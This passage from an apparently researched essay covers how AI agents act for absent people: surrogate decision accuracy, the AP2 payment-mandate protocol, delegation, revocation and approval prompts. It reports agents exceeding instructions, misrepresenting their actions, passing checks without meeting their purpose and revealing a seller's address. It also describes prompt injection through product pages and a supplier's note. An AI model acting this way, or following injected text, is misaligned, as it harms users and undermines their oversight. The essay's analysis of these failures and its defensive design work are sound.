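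The finding about discussion is surprising, and other evidence is less clear. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier conversations were associated with markedly higher accuracy. The review's median agreement, 71%, is close to the older figure. Some errors may have little to do with what the surrogate knows. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people meant to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and that different attitudes to risk might explain some of their mistakes.

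Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because a high score is easy to reach when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* describes a scenario in which 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot. Surrogates predicted 87% of the choices correctly, but they identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure. A stranger who guessed "the drug" every time would have been right in 90.5% of cases.

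Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the surrogates' answers were shuffled randomly among patients. Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the clot scenario pₑ is about 0.86, so kappa is about 0.07. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

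### What an average can predict

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule based on what most Americans want, using no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates, who knew the patients, scored 78.4% in the same scenarios, so they had no measurable advantage over the rule. These scenarios were easier than those in the full review.

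Language models show a similar pattern when asked to predict how a particular person will answer a survey. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four public datasets in which a model had received a description of each participant. In all four, predicting that each participant would give the average answer of the others was more accurate than using the model's predictions.

Ahn and colleagues then separated the parts of an answer:

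answer = average answer + general tendency + particular leaning + noise

The variation in people's answers around the average has three parts. The general tendency is how far a person's answers usually lie above or below average. The particular leaning is specific to one question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again. In a dataset where people answered twice, about four weeks apart, the particular leaning made up 54.8% of the variation, noise 38.8% and the general tendency 6.4%.

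The model recovered about a tenth of a person's particular leaning on a question, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it. For an agent that buys groceries, a person's single remark that they hate coriander is therefore better evidence than a long description of their age, personality and habits.

Richer descriptions helped only a little. In one of the datasets, a model explained 0.1% of the variation around the average with no description of the participant, 2.2% with demographic details, and 4.4% with the full record of the participant's earlier surveys. Four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The agents launched in September 2026 run on newer models, and survey answers are not purchases, so these percentages are not error rates for errands. They do show that a model can look accurate about people in general while predicting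 little of how one person differs from the average.

### Software that predicts a patient's choice

Surrogates' disappointing record has led ethicists to propose software to help them. The 2007 rule was the first step. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. They would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, and use the results to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose.

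Critics objected that such a prediction would treat the patient as a member of a group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds by proposing a version that uses a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts and medical records. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want.

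Nobody has yet completed and formally tested that system. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp and colleagues, 2026) cites a prototype that other researchers built with somewhat different methods and that was up to 70.6% accurate. That is slightly above the 68% for human surrogates, but the two figures come from different studies with different questions. A fair comparison would test the software, the surrogates and a simple rule like the one from 2007 on the same patients and scenarios.

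Earp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models answered questions on behalf of about 1,000 people after two-hour interviews. According to Ahn and colleagues, the models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues report this as an accuracy of about 85%, but it does not mean that 85% of the predictions were right. The result is impressive, though the interviews were at least twelve times as long as those in Project Deal.

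Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient's messages and records contain a clear statement about treatment, because relatives can read it for themselves. If they contain nothing relevant, the model will fall back on patterns from the general population and may present them in the patient's own style, so that a guess looks like evidence. Fine-tuning also removes the date of a remark, its audience and whether it was a joke. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the records and show relatives the patient's own words, with the date and source.

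The argument is convincing when a single statement settles the matter, but weaker when many small clues point the same way. Ahn and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical model, using earlier survey records that did not contain the question, could predict how people departed from the average better than the language model did. Marchegiani could answer that the statistical model had learned from other participants how to interpret those records, which is the reliance on group patterns she objects to. That objection matters for a decision about life support, but few people would mind if an agent chose their coffee because customers with similar orders had liked it.

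Objections remain even if the software becomes accurate. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often say too little about the preferences of marginalised patients. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates. Twenty-one supported using a predictor, but many thought surrogates should decide what to do with its answer. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

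Earp and colleagues concede that no one can fully verify a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because the patient may die or may recover with different views. Predictions by an agent that runs errands are easier to check because its principal usually comes back. Developers could have the agent write down a guess before each question it asks and compare the guess with the reply, to learn how often it misjudges that person. They could also adapt an idea that Earp and colleagues attribute to the ethicists Ballantyne and Style, in which software drafts a patient's advance directive and the patient corrects it while still able to. A traveller could similarly correct an agent's list of assumptions before boarding the plane.

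### Three sources of error

An agent can misjudge an absent person because it lacks a fact, because the person has changed their mind, or because the person has no settled preference until they see the thing. One way to tell these errors apart is to ask when the person could have given the right answer.

| Source of error | Example | When could the person have answered correctly? | Could a better model remove it? |
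|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The man already owns the snowboard | When giving the instruction | Often |
| Changed wish | He has since taken up skiing | Only just before the purchase | Only if something reveals the change |
| Preference formed on seeing | He dislikes how the board feels under his feet | Only after trying it | No, though it could make better guesses |

A better model can deal with **missing facts** by asking more useful questions in a ten-minute interview, noticing an old receipt for a snowboard in the owner's email, or making better use of the information it already has. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of the decisions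 in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

A more intelligent agent would still lack facts that nobody has recorded or that it has no permission to see. It could avoid more mistakes if it could read all its principal's messages and look through their cupboards with a camera, but many people would reasonably prefer an occasional mistake, such as the purchase of a snowboard they already own, to that loss of privacy.

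**Changed wishes** cause errors that are harder to remove. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of preferences about end-of-life care in which most patients' wishes were stable, but those of about 30% changed unpredictably. The random variation in people's answers that Ahn and colleagues measured sets a similar limit, because no predictor can explain it. That variation includes both real changes of mind and careless answers, so it does not show how often people's wishes change. A more capable agent might see that a ski trip has disappeared from the calendar and infer that its principal no longer needs the board. But if he has lost interest in snowboarding and told nobody, even an agent that read his records perfectly would buy the board. The remedy is to ask again shortly before acting, or to put an expiry date on the original permission.

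Some **preferences form only when a person sees the thing**, so there may be nothing for the agent to discover beforehand. A couple may sincerely say they want a quiet flat, then visit one beside a busy market and love it. They still want quiet in general, but they had never had to weigh it against that particular street.

A good friend may know that someone will enjoy a film before that person has heard of it. A model with years of a person's past reactions might become just as good at such predictions, and could then find better flats for the couple to visit. But its forecast would still be a guess about a preference that does not yet exist, and the couple would have to live with the result if it was wrong. The agent could book the viewing and leave the lease unsigned, or buy the snowboard only from a shop that takes returns, so that its principal can decide after seeing what it has found.

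## How can permission be given in advance and checked?

An absent person can't correct an agent's guesses while it works, so any limits have to be in place before they leave. Those limits are more reliable if someone other than the agent checks them. Payment companies have developed such checks furthest, because they already verify who is paying before money moves. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that let an agent prove to a shop that its user authorised a purchase.

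Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop it. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is absent, and that the version number marks it as a pre-release.

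### Roles, mandates and two modes

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, divides a purchase among five roles, though one company may play several of them:

- The **shopping agent** finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The **merchant** sells the goods.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details.
- The **merchant payment processor** takes the payment for the merchant.
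- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it does not allow a language model to run the trusted surface. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads, such as a product page, contains instructions that take control of the agent. The agent might then show the user one set of terms and get approval for another. Ordinary code therefore has to display the terms and carry out every later check.

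The approved terms form a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to put together, and a closed mandate authorises one purchase whose details are final.

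In AP2's "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished cart and its price and approves the closed mandates. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves open mandates and leaves, and the agent later signs the closed ones. On the scale of presence used for the keyboard sale, the user approves the final act in the first mode and only limits in the second. "Present" here means being at a screen, so a user who approves a sofa on a phone counts as present even if nobody has tried the sofa in person.

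### One purchase from start to finish

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for buying a pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9. The user will pay up to $200, and the mandates expire after one hour. The process relies on digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature, made with a secret key, shows who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the document produces a different hash.

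The purchase follows the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. **Request.** The user tells the agent what to buy, and the agent repeats back what it has understood. It then drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair of these trainers from one named shop. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop, for that purchase only.
2. **Approval.** The trusted surface displays both mandates. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so only the agent with the matching secret key can use it. The user can now leave.
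3. **Cart.** The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of it: one pair of trainers for $199, returnable within 30 days.
4. **Closed mandates.** The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199 and a closed checkout mandate. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed cart, so neither works for a different cart.
5. **Payment check.** The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. If the payment is within the limits, the provider releases a token, a code that can pay for this purchase.
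6. **Shop check.** The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop confirms that the cart has not changed and contains only what the user allowed.
7. **Payment.** The processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

In the sample data, the agent signs both closed mandates within 20 seconds of the user's approval. If the shop had charged $205, the credential provider would have had to refuse. It must also refuse if the mandate contains a limit that its software does not recognise. If a shop or credential provider cannot verify a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished purchase, which turns a Human Not Present purchase into a Human Present one. If the user can't be reached, the purchase does not go through, which is a safe fallback for most shopping.

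The shop does not normally learn the user's $200 limit, because the limit is in the payment mandate and the shop receives the checkout mandate. This protects the user from a shop that would raise its price to $200 if it knew the limit. The protection is weaker if the shop also processes its own payments, which AP2 permits.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. An hour is enough to buy trainers that are already on sale, but another of AP2's examples, buying shoes when the price falls below $100, could take weeks. The longer the mandate lasts, the more likely the user is to change their mind or buy the shoes elsewhere.

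Another of its examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Code can check the price and the number of tickets, but "close" has to be turned into a list of acceptable seats before the user signs. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, but they must also supply an exact procedure for checking them, which isn't possible for a limit that depends on taste.

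### What the record proves

In a dispute, an investigator can collect the checkout mandate, the payment mandate and the two receipts, and recalculate the hashes to confirm that they belong to the same purchase. If everything matches, the documents are evidence of what the user and each company saw. For example, if a user claims to have set a limit of $150, the investigator can produce the signed limit of $200. If the shop sends silver trainers, the investigator can show that it signed a cart containing gold ones. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records or who bears the loss.

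The record cannot show that the agent understood its user. Suppose the user wanted running shoes and the agent drafted a mandate for collectors' trainers. If the user approves it without reading closely, every later check will succeed. A malicious product page might also lead an agent to choose a bad product within the limits. AP2's designers accept this and claim only that the limits cap the damage.

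The value of the user's signature also depends on who holds the key. A bank or wallet may run the trusted surface, but AP2 also lets the agent's maker run it and sign with the company's own key. In that case, the mandate proves only that the company recorded the user's approval. If someone disputes a purchase the company's agent made, an approval signed through an independent wallet would be stronger evidence.

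Another weakness is that an agent could try to use one open mandate to buy two pairs of trainers. AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but payment companies may reject a second purchase and do not have to. The rule therefore relies partly on the agent, which AP2's designers otherwise treat as a possible attacker. The designers suggest that ordinary code should control the agent's key, which would help if the agent's maker writes that code well. Requiring the credential provider to refuse the second purchase would be safer.

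The documentation defines a price ceiling in whole cents but gives "100.50" as an example, which software might read as about one dollar. Its code samples use simulated payment companies, so they show that the steps work together but not how well the system resists real fraud.

### Payment law and the absent payer

Even a valid mandate may not be enough for the payment to go through. The European Union and the United Kingdom require strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means payers must prove who they are with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a phone and a fingerprint. AP2's glossary describes a related requirement, dynamic linking, which ties the authentication to the transaction so that the payer explicitly consents to the amount and the payee.

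A Human Present purchase fits this requirement well, since the user sees $199 and the name of the shop before confirming. In a Human Not Present purchase, the user confirms earlier and approves only a maximum of $200. The sample mandate names one shop, but a mandate can list several, in which case the payee is also undecided. As a technical specification, AP2 cannot determine whether regulators and banks must accept a maximum as consent to the final amount.

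In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Downes attributes Britain's current lack of fully autonomous shopping agents largely to payment regulations that require "active consent" at the point of sale. An agent can still compare shops and fill the cart, but the customer must be reachable when it is time to pay.

The rules do allow some payments in the payer's absence, such as subscriptions and direct debits, because the payer agreed to them beforehand. Open banking, which lets other companies start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's permission, also supports standing mandates with set limits. But someone with a subscription has chosen the company and usually knows what each payment is for, whereas an agent might choose both the company and the purchase. A mandate to buy one product from one shop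 for at most $200 is fairly close to a subscription, much closer than a request to spend up to $200 on a present from any shop.

Banks can also interrupt a purchase. AP2 lets any party to a payment challenge it through existing methods such as 3-D Secure, in which a bank may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment in the bank's app. This helps prevent fraud, but a user on a long flight cannot respond, and the agent must not respond for them.

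None of these rules would have helped Matt Robb in the keyboard sale. He was receiving money rather than paying it, and payment law does not govern when an agent may reveal where someone lives.

### Permission for more than purchases

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, propose a more general system that they call authenticated delegation. Any website, person or other agent that deals with an AI agent should be able to verify whom it represents and what that person has allowed. They distinguish three requirements:

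- **Authentication** confirms who someone is. An airline could confirm that an agent represents a particular customer.
- **Authorisation** determines what the agent may do, such as book a flight for up to $400.
- **Auditability** lets everyone involved check that nobody has altered the credentials and claims on which the booking relied.

An agent can meet one of these requirements and still fail another. Muse really was Robb's agent, so keeping his address private would have required a narrower authorisation, not better authentication.

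The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is. The user signs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token that lists what the agent may do. When the agent visits the airline's website, the airline asks the identity provider to confirm the token. The airline also stores the card details and enforces the spending limit. This is safer than giving the agent a card number and telling it to stay within budget, because a prompt injection could make the agent ignore that instruction.

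South and colleagues think ordinary language is too easy to misread or manipulate to be the main safeguard. Under their proposal, users write their wishes in their own words, and a language model translates these into exact permissions for the users to correct and approve. In their example, a user gives an agent access to the folders for one project but not to those with financial information, and the model turns this into a list of allowed and forbidden folders. Wishes that the model cannot translate would remain as guidance to the agent.

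The paper acknowledges that the translation may be wrong, that users may have to sign in repeatedly, and that large identity providers could learn even more about people. It argues that an imperfect system would still improve security immediately, but it does not test the design on users.

South and colleagues' proposal is also difficult to apply to errands because it would mainly limit which resources an agent can reach, such as files, accounts and websites. Such a limit would have protected Robb only if the agent had needed separate permissions for his address and his Marketplace messages.

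### Taking permission back

A user should also be able to cancel a permission before it expires. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, explains why this is impossible when people share a password. It describes a nightclub that admits each member by a secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the club can't tell which of them came in, and the member can't shut the friend out without changing the code for both. The report calls this impersonation. In true delegation, the friend would have a separate code that the member could cancel at any time.

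Agents that log in as their users have the same problem. South and colleagues criticised OpenAI's Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent, for relying on stored logins, which made it harder for users to withdraw access or check what the agent had done.

AP2 gives each agent its own key but has few provisions for cancellation. It recommends that agents let users manage active mandates and notify them about what is happening, but the published steps for verifying a mandate do not include checking whether the user has cancelled it. If the user can cancel only through the agent, a faulty agent might not act on the cancellation, so a short expiry time is more dependable protection. In the trainers example, the user would wait at most an hour for the mandate to expire.

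Expiry also protects people who are out of reach, such as someone on a flight who can't cancel a permission. Bucci and colleagues add that expiry lets a company delete its record of a cancelled permission once the permission would have expired anyway. They acknowledge that very short permissions can make an agent less useful, because the user has to keep renewing them.

Open banking offers a model for cancelling permission. *Cancel a Mandate*, from the payment company Acquired.com, describes a page that shows the customer's bank, the last two digits of the account, the payee and the limits. The customer selects "Cancel Mandate" and sees a warning that cancellation is irreversible. The page is separate from any agent, so the customer can cancel without an agent's cooperation.

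Cancelling a permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. If Robb had cancelled Muse's access at 9:20 pm, the buyer would still have had Robb's address and been outside the building. Someone would have had to tell the buyer that the sale was off. A cancel button for errands should therefore show the user who is waiting and offer to notify them.

### May an agent pass its authority on?

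An AI agent might delegate part of an errand to another agent or a person. For human agents, the common law's general rule is that someone who has received authority from a principal may not pass it on. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857) explains this rule and an important exception.

Edward Eldridge, who lived in New York, gave Zenas Cobb of Chicago a power of attorney to recover a property on Randolph Street. Cobb asked a lawyer, Francis Kales, to deliver a written demand to the occupier, Charles Holway. Holway refused to leave, and Kales started a lawsuit. The trial court excluded the demand from the evidence because it thought Cobb had no right to have someone else deliver it, and Eldridge lost.

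The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the rule applies when the principal places personal confidence in the agent, or when the task requires skill or judgment. Delivering a letter requires "neither confidence, skill, discretion or judgment", and Eldridge lost nothing when Kales did it instead of Cobb. The court also noted that Cobb needed a lawyer to bring the lawsuit because he could not appear in court for Eldridge himself.

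This rule does not bind software, but designers can still follow it. An agent selling a keyboard could use another program to resize a photograph or print a postage label, because the seller has no reason to care which program does it. It should not let another agent bargain with buyers, because bargaining takes judgment. It also should not hire a stranger to unlock the seller's home and fetch the keyboard. That errand takes little skill, but the seller needs to trust whoever does it.

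Bucci and colleagues oppose technical bans on delegating permissions, because people and programs can get round them. Someone who isn't allowed to delegate can share a password or relay another person's requests, and the records then no longer show who did what. They would rather let each delegate pass on some of the permissions they have received, in a chain where every link can be traced and cancelled separately. If Alice's delegate Bob gives a permission to Carol and she misuses it, Alice can hold Bob responsible and Bob can hold Carol responsible.

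The common-law rule and this proposal are compatible if the chain of delegation records what each party may decide. For example, a seller could let an agent delegate the printing of labels but not the choice of buyer. The agent might still delegate that choice, but the seller could then show that it had broken a clear instruction.

The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. Because the user's open mandate names one agent's key, a second agent cannot use the mandate by itself. But the first agent could sign a purchase that it let the second agent choose, and the merchant would not know. The *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol* (July 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a way to delegate between agents and to pass on notice of a cancellation.

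### A mandate for the keyboard sale

A written mandate for Robb's sale could look like this. The asking price of 15 Canadian dollars is real, and the other figures are invented.

> 1. The agent may sell only the keyboard in this listing.
> 2. It may not accept less than $12 or suggest that the seller would.
> 3. It may not reveal the seller's address, or anything that would help someone find it, until the seller has approved the buyer, the price and the pickup time. It may then give the address only to that buyer.
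> 4. Pickup must be between 6 and 8 pm.
> 5. It must ask the seller before accepting an offer or changing a pickup time, and whenever a buyer makes an unusual request.
> 6. It must say that its messages are automatic. It may not say that the seller is at home unless the seller has confirmed this for that visit.
> 7. If the seller does not answer within an hour, it must tell the buyer that there is no agreement and not to come.
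> 8. It may not let anyone else bargain, choose the buyer or learn the address.
> 9. This permission ends when the keyboard is sold, when the seller cancels it, or on Sunday at 9 pm. The agent must then tell anyone still waiting for an answer that the offer has ended.

Following the method of South and colleagues, a language model could translate the central terms into an exact rule for the seller to approve:

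accept an offer only if price ≥ $12, and 18:00 ≤ pickup time ≤ 20:00, and the seller has approved this buyer, price and time, and the mandate has not ended

The minimum price is useful even though the seller approves each sale, because the agent can turn down an offer of $5 without asking the seller. The table separates what ordinary code can check from what depends on the agent's judgment.

| Term | What code can check | What needs judgment |
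|---|---|---|
| Minimum price | The number in a formal offer | Whether "I might be flexible" hints at a lower price |
| Address | Whether the seller's approval is on file before the address is released | Whether a remark about a nearby café gives the location away |
| Pickup hours | Whether 7:30 pm is within the limits | What a buyer means by "after work" |
| Asking first | Whether the seller approved the offer or the new time | Whether a buyer's request is unusual |
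| Honest messages | Whether each message has an "automatic" label | Whether a message implies that the seller is at home |
| No reply | Whether an hour has passed | Whether the buyer has already set out |
| Passing the task on | Whether the agent has contacted another agent or hired someone through a connected service | Whether outside help amounts to choosing the buyer |
| End of permission | The date, a cancellation or a completed sale | Who is still waiting for an answer |

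Code can check the price and time only if the agent has to make a deal through a form with separate fields for them. In an open chat, the agent can close a sale with "sure, come by whenever", which contains no number for the code to check. This could also explain Muse's other reported error, in which it apparently went below Robb's minimum for another item. The agent could still hint at a lower price in conversation, but the hint would not bind anyone until the agent completed the form.

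The best way to protect the address is to keep it from the agent. If ordinary code stores the address and inserts it into a message only after the seller approves the visit, the agent cannot reveal it earlier, either by misunderstanding its instructions or because a buyer tricks it. The agent may know other details, such as the neighbourhood shown in the listing, so it still needs the broader instruction about clues.

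A written instruction is better than none, even for terms that need judgment. The models Pochampally tested followed written policies reliably, although the scenarios were short and artificial. A buyer who presses the agent for half an hour would be a harder test.

The seller could reuse most of these nine rules for every listing and change only the price, hours and end date, so the rules may be less excessive for a $15 keyboard than they seem. Some buyers will go elsewhere when the seller is slow to answer, but the seller could relax the rules where less is at stake. If buyers collect from a staffed pickup point instead of a home, for example, the agent could agree on a time without asking the seller.

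AP2 could not enforce this mandate in its current form, because AP2 mandates cover only purchases and payments. Developers can define new types of mandate, but someone other than the agent would still have to check them. When an agent buys trainers, the shop and the credential provider check the mandate. A private buyer on Marketplace has no software for reading mandates, so the platform would have to check them. Meta runs both Marketplace and Muse, which makes this technically easier but means the company would be checking its own agent.

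The platform could also let the buyer check whether the seller has approved a visit. Once the seller had approved it, ordinary code could mark the conversation "pickup confirmed by the seller", a label the agent could not create or imitate. The label would have been missing on the evening of the keyboard sale, which would have given the buyer a reason to stay at home.

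## Does asking for approval keep the person in control?

Some terms of a mandate need judgment, usually supplied through an approval prompt, which makes the agent wait until its principal says yes or no. Muse and OpenAI's dots both use such prompts, for good reasons. The principal may know something the agent doesn't, such as that he already owns the snowboard. Saying no usually does little harm if the agent has not acted yet. A prompt can also let the principal decide about a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the mandate.

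Approval prompts stop some unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 American adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 60% of the unrequested ones and approved 94% of the necessary ones. Without prompts, the assistant would have carried out all 18.

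But these participants also approved 40% of the actions they had not asked for, and they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants did and many travellers would welcome. Without that call, they still approved about a third of the unrequested actions.

### Failures that people overlook

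An approval prompt helps only if the person can recognise that something is wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how agents depart from what their users expect. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. One user described "babysitting" most of an agent's actions, which took several times longer than doing the work alone.

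The researchers read posts to build a list of failure types, used a language model to look for types they had missed, and then had the model classify the whole collection. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Categories | Share of failures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 3 | 29.0% | Keeps running without progress, wastes resources or stops too early |
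| Adherence | 4 | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took, or misstates its tools, surroundings or sources |
| Autonomy boundaries | 6 | 15.7% | Does more than the user asked, or judges wrongly when to ask |
| Social norms | 4 | 6.8% | Sounds too certain, flatters the user or gives in too easily |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | Reveals data to someone who should not have it |
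| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | 1.9% | Passes a check without achieving its purpose |

These figures do not measure how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about striking failures than dull ones, and many of the posts come from communities for programmers. In a check against human judgments, the model also missed about a third of the failures.

Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, 45% of them software engineers. Each participant read scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether that kind of failure had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Each category of failure had happened to at least one participant, but only about half of the participants could describe a specific failure when asked at the start to recall one without help. The order of the categories on Reddit was unrelated to how many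 participants had experienced each one.

Participants tended to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, bypassing a security control scored 4.24, exposing information scored 4.14, and asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.93. Participants considered taking a consequential step without asking both severe and hard to notice.

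The participants predicted what they would notice, but Mittal and colleagues did not test those predictions. People may also judge a failure as worse because it is hidden. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible. Practice may have taught them to spot it, but the difference could also arise because anyone who had overlooked the failure would have said they had never experienced it.

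Approval prompts directly address the problem of an agent acting without asking, but they do little about misrepresentation, because the person reading the prompt often relies on the agent's own description of what it has done. They also don't ensure that the agent does what the person approved. One user complained that the agent did something other than the plan they had approved, a type of failure that accounted for 11.5% of the total.

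### How often people say yes

Developers of programming agents have published detailed data on approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

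People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

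Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible for a programmer who has the agent's work on screen, though an agent that runs without prompts also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. This kind of supervision offers little protection to someone who is on a plane while the agent runs an errand, because they can't easily watch or step in.

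An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that users are careless or that they trust the agent. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful person should approve those 97. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. To tell careful approval from careless approval, researchers need to include requests that they know people should refuse.

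### An experiment on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it. Anthropic's August 2026 report on Claude Code describes an experiment that comes close to measuring it. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the prompt's text had changed.

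Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline often called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability.

Every tester should have refused, so the experiment measures missed dangers, which the 97% figure cannot do. It does not show whether the testers failed to read the command or misunderstood it. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic checker.

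People can do much better when a prompt describes an everyday action in plain words. In Yan's experiment, 27 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action (79%) refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, compared with 13.6% for the dangerous command. The comparison is loose because the participants, requests and session lengths all differed, but it suggests that the results for programmers should not be applied directly to household errands.

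### What a question is worth when people stop checking

The earlier rule for when an agent should ask multiplies the average loss from the agent's errors by q, the chance that asking catches an error. If people approve without looking, q falls, and the value of asking falls in proportion. The table applies three values of q to two earlier examples, giving a buyer the home address and choosing a substitute dessert for a dinner party. Both examples use invented figures.

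| Chance that asking catches the error (q) | Average loss prevented by asking about the address | Error rate above which asking about the dessert is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 | 3% |
| 17% | $17 | 15% |
| 5% | $5 | 50% |

At 5%, the agent should ask about the dessert only if it gets at least half of such choices wrong. Asking about the address is still worthwhile, since it prevents an average loss of $5 for fifty cents' worth of attention. But it gives very little protection, because the average loss from acting without asking is $100, and $95 of that remains.

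The rule treats each question separately, so it overlooks that a prompt added as a precaution may make the user less safe by weakening the other prompts. Suppose the agent in the example asks fifty trivial questions before the one about the address, and q falls from 17% to 5%, as it did for the testers. The trivial questions then reduce the protection from the important one by $12, in addition to interrupting the user fifty times.

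### Prompts that come too late or show too little

A person can read an approval request carefully and still approve something they would have forbidden, because the agent made the harmful decision earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

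The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed the requests in one of four ways.

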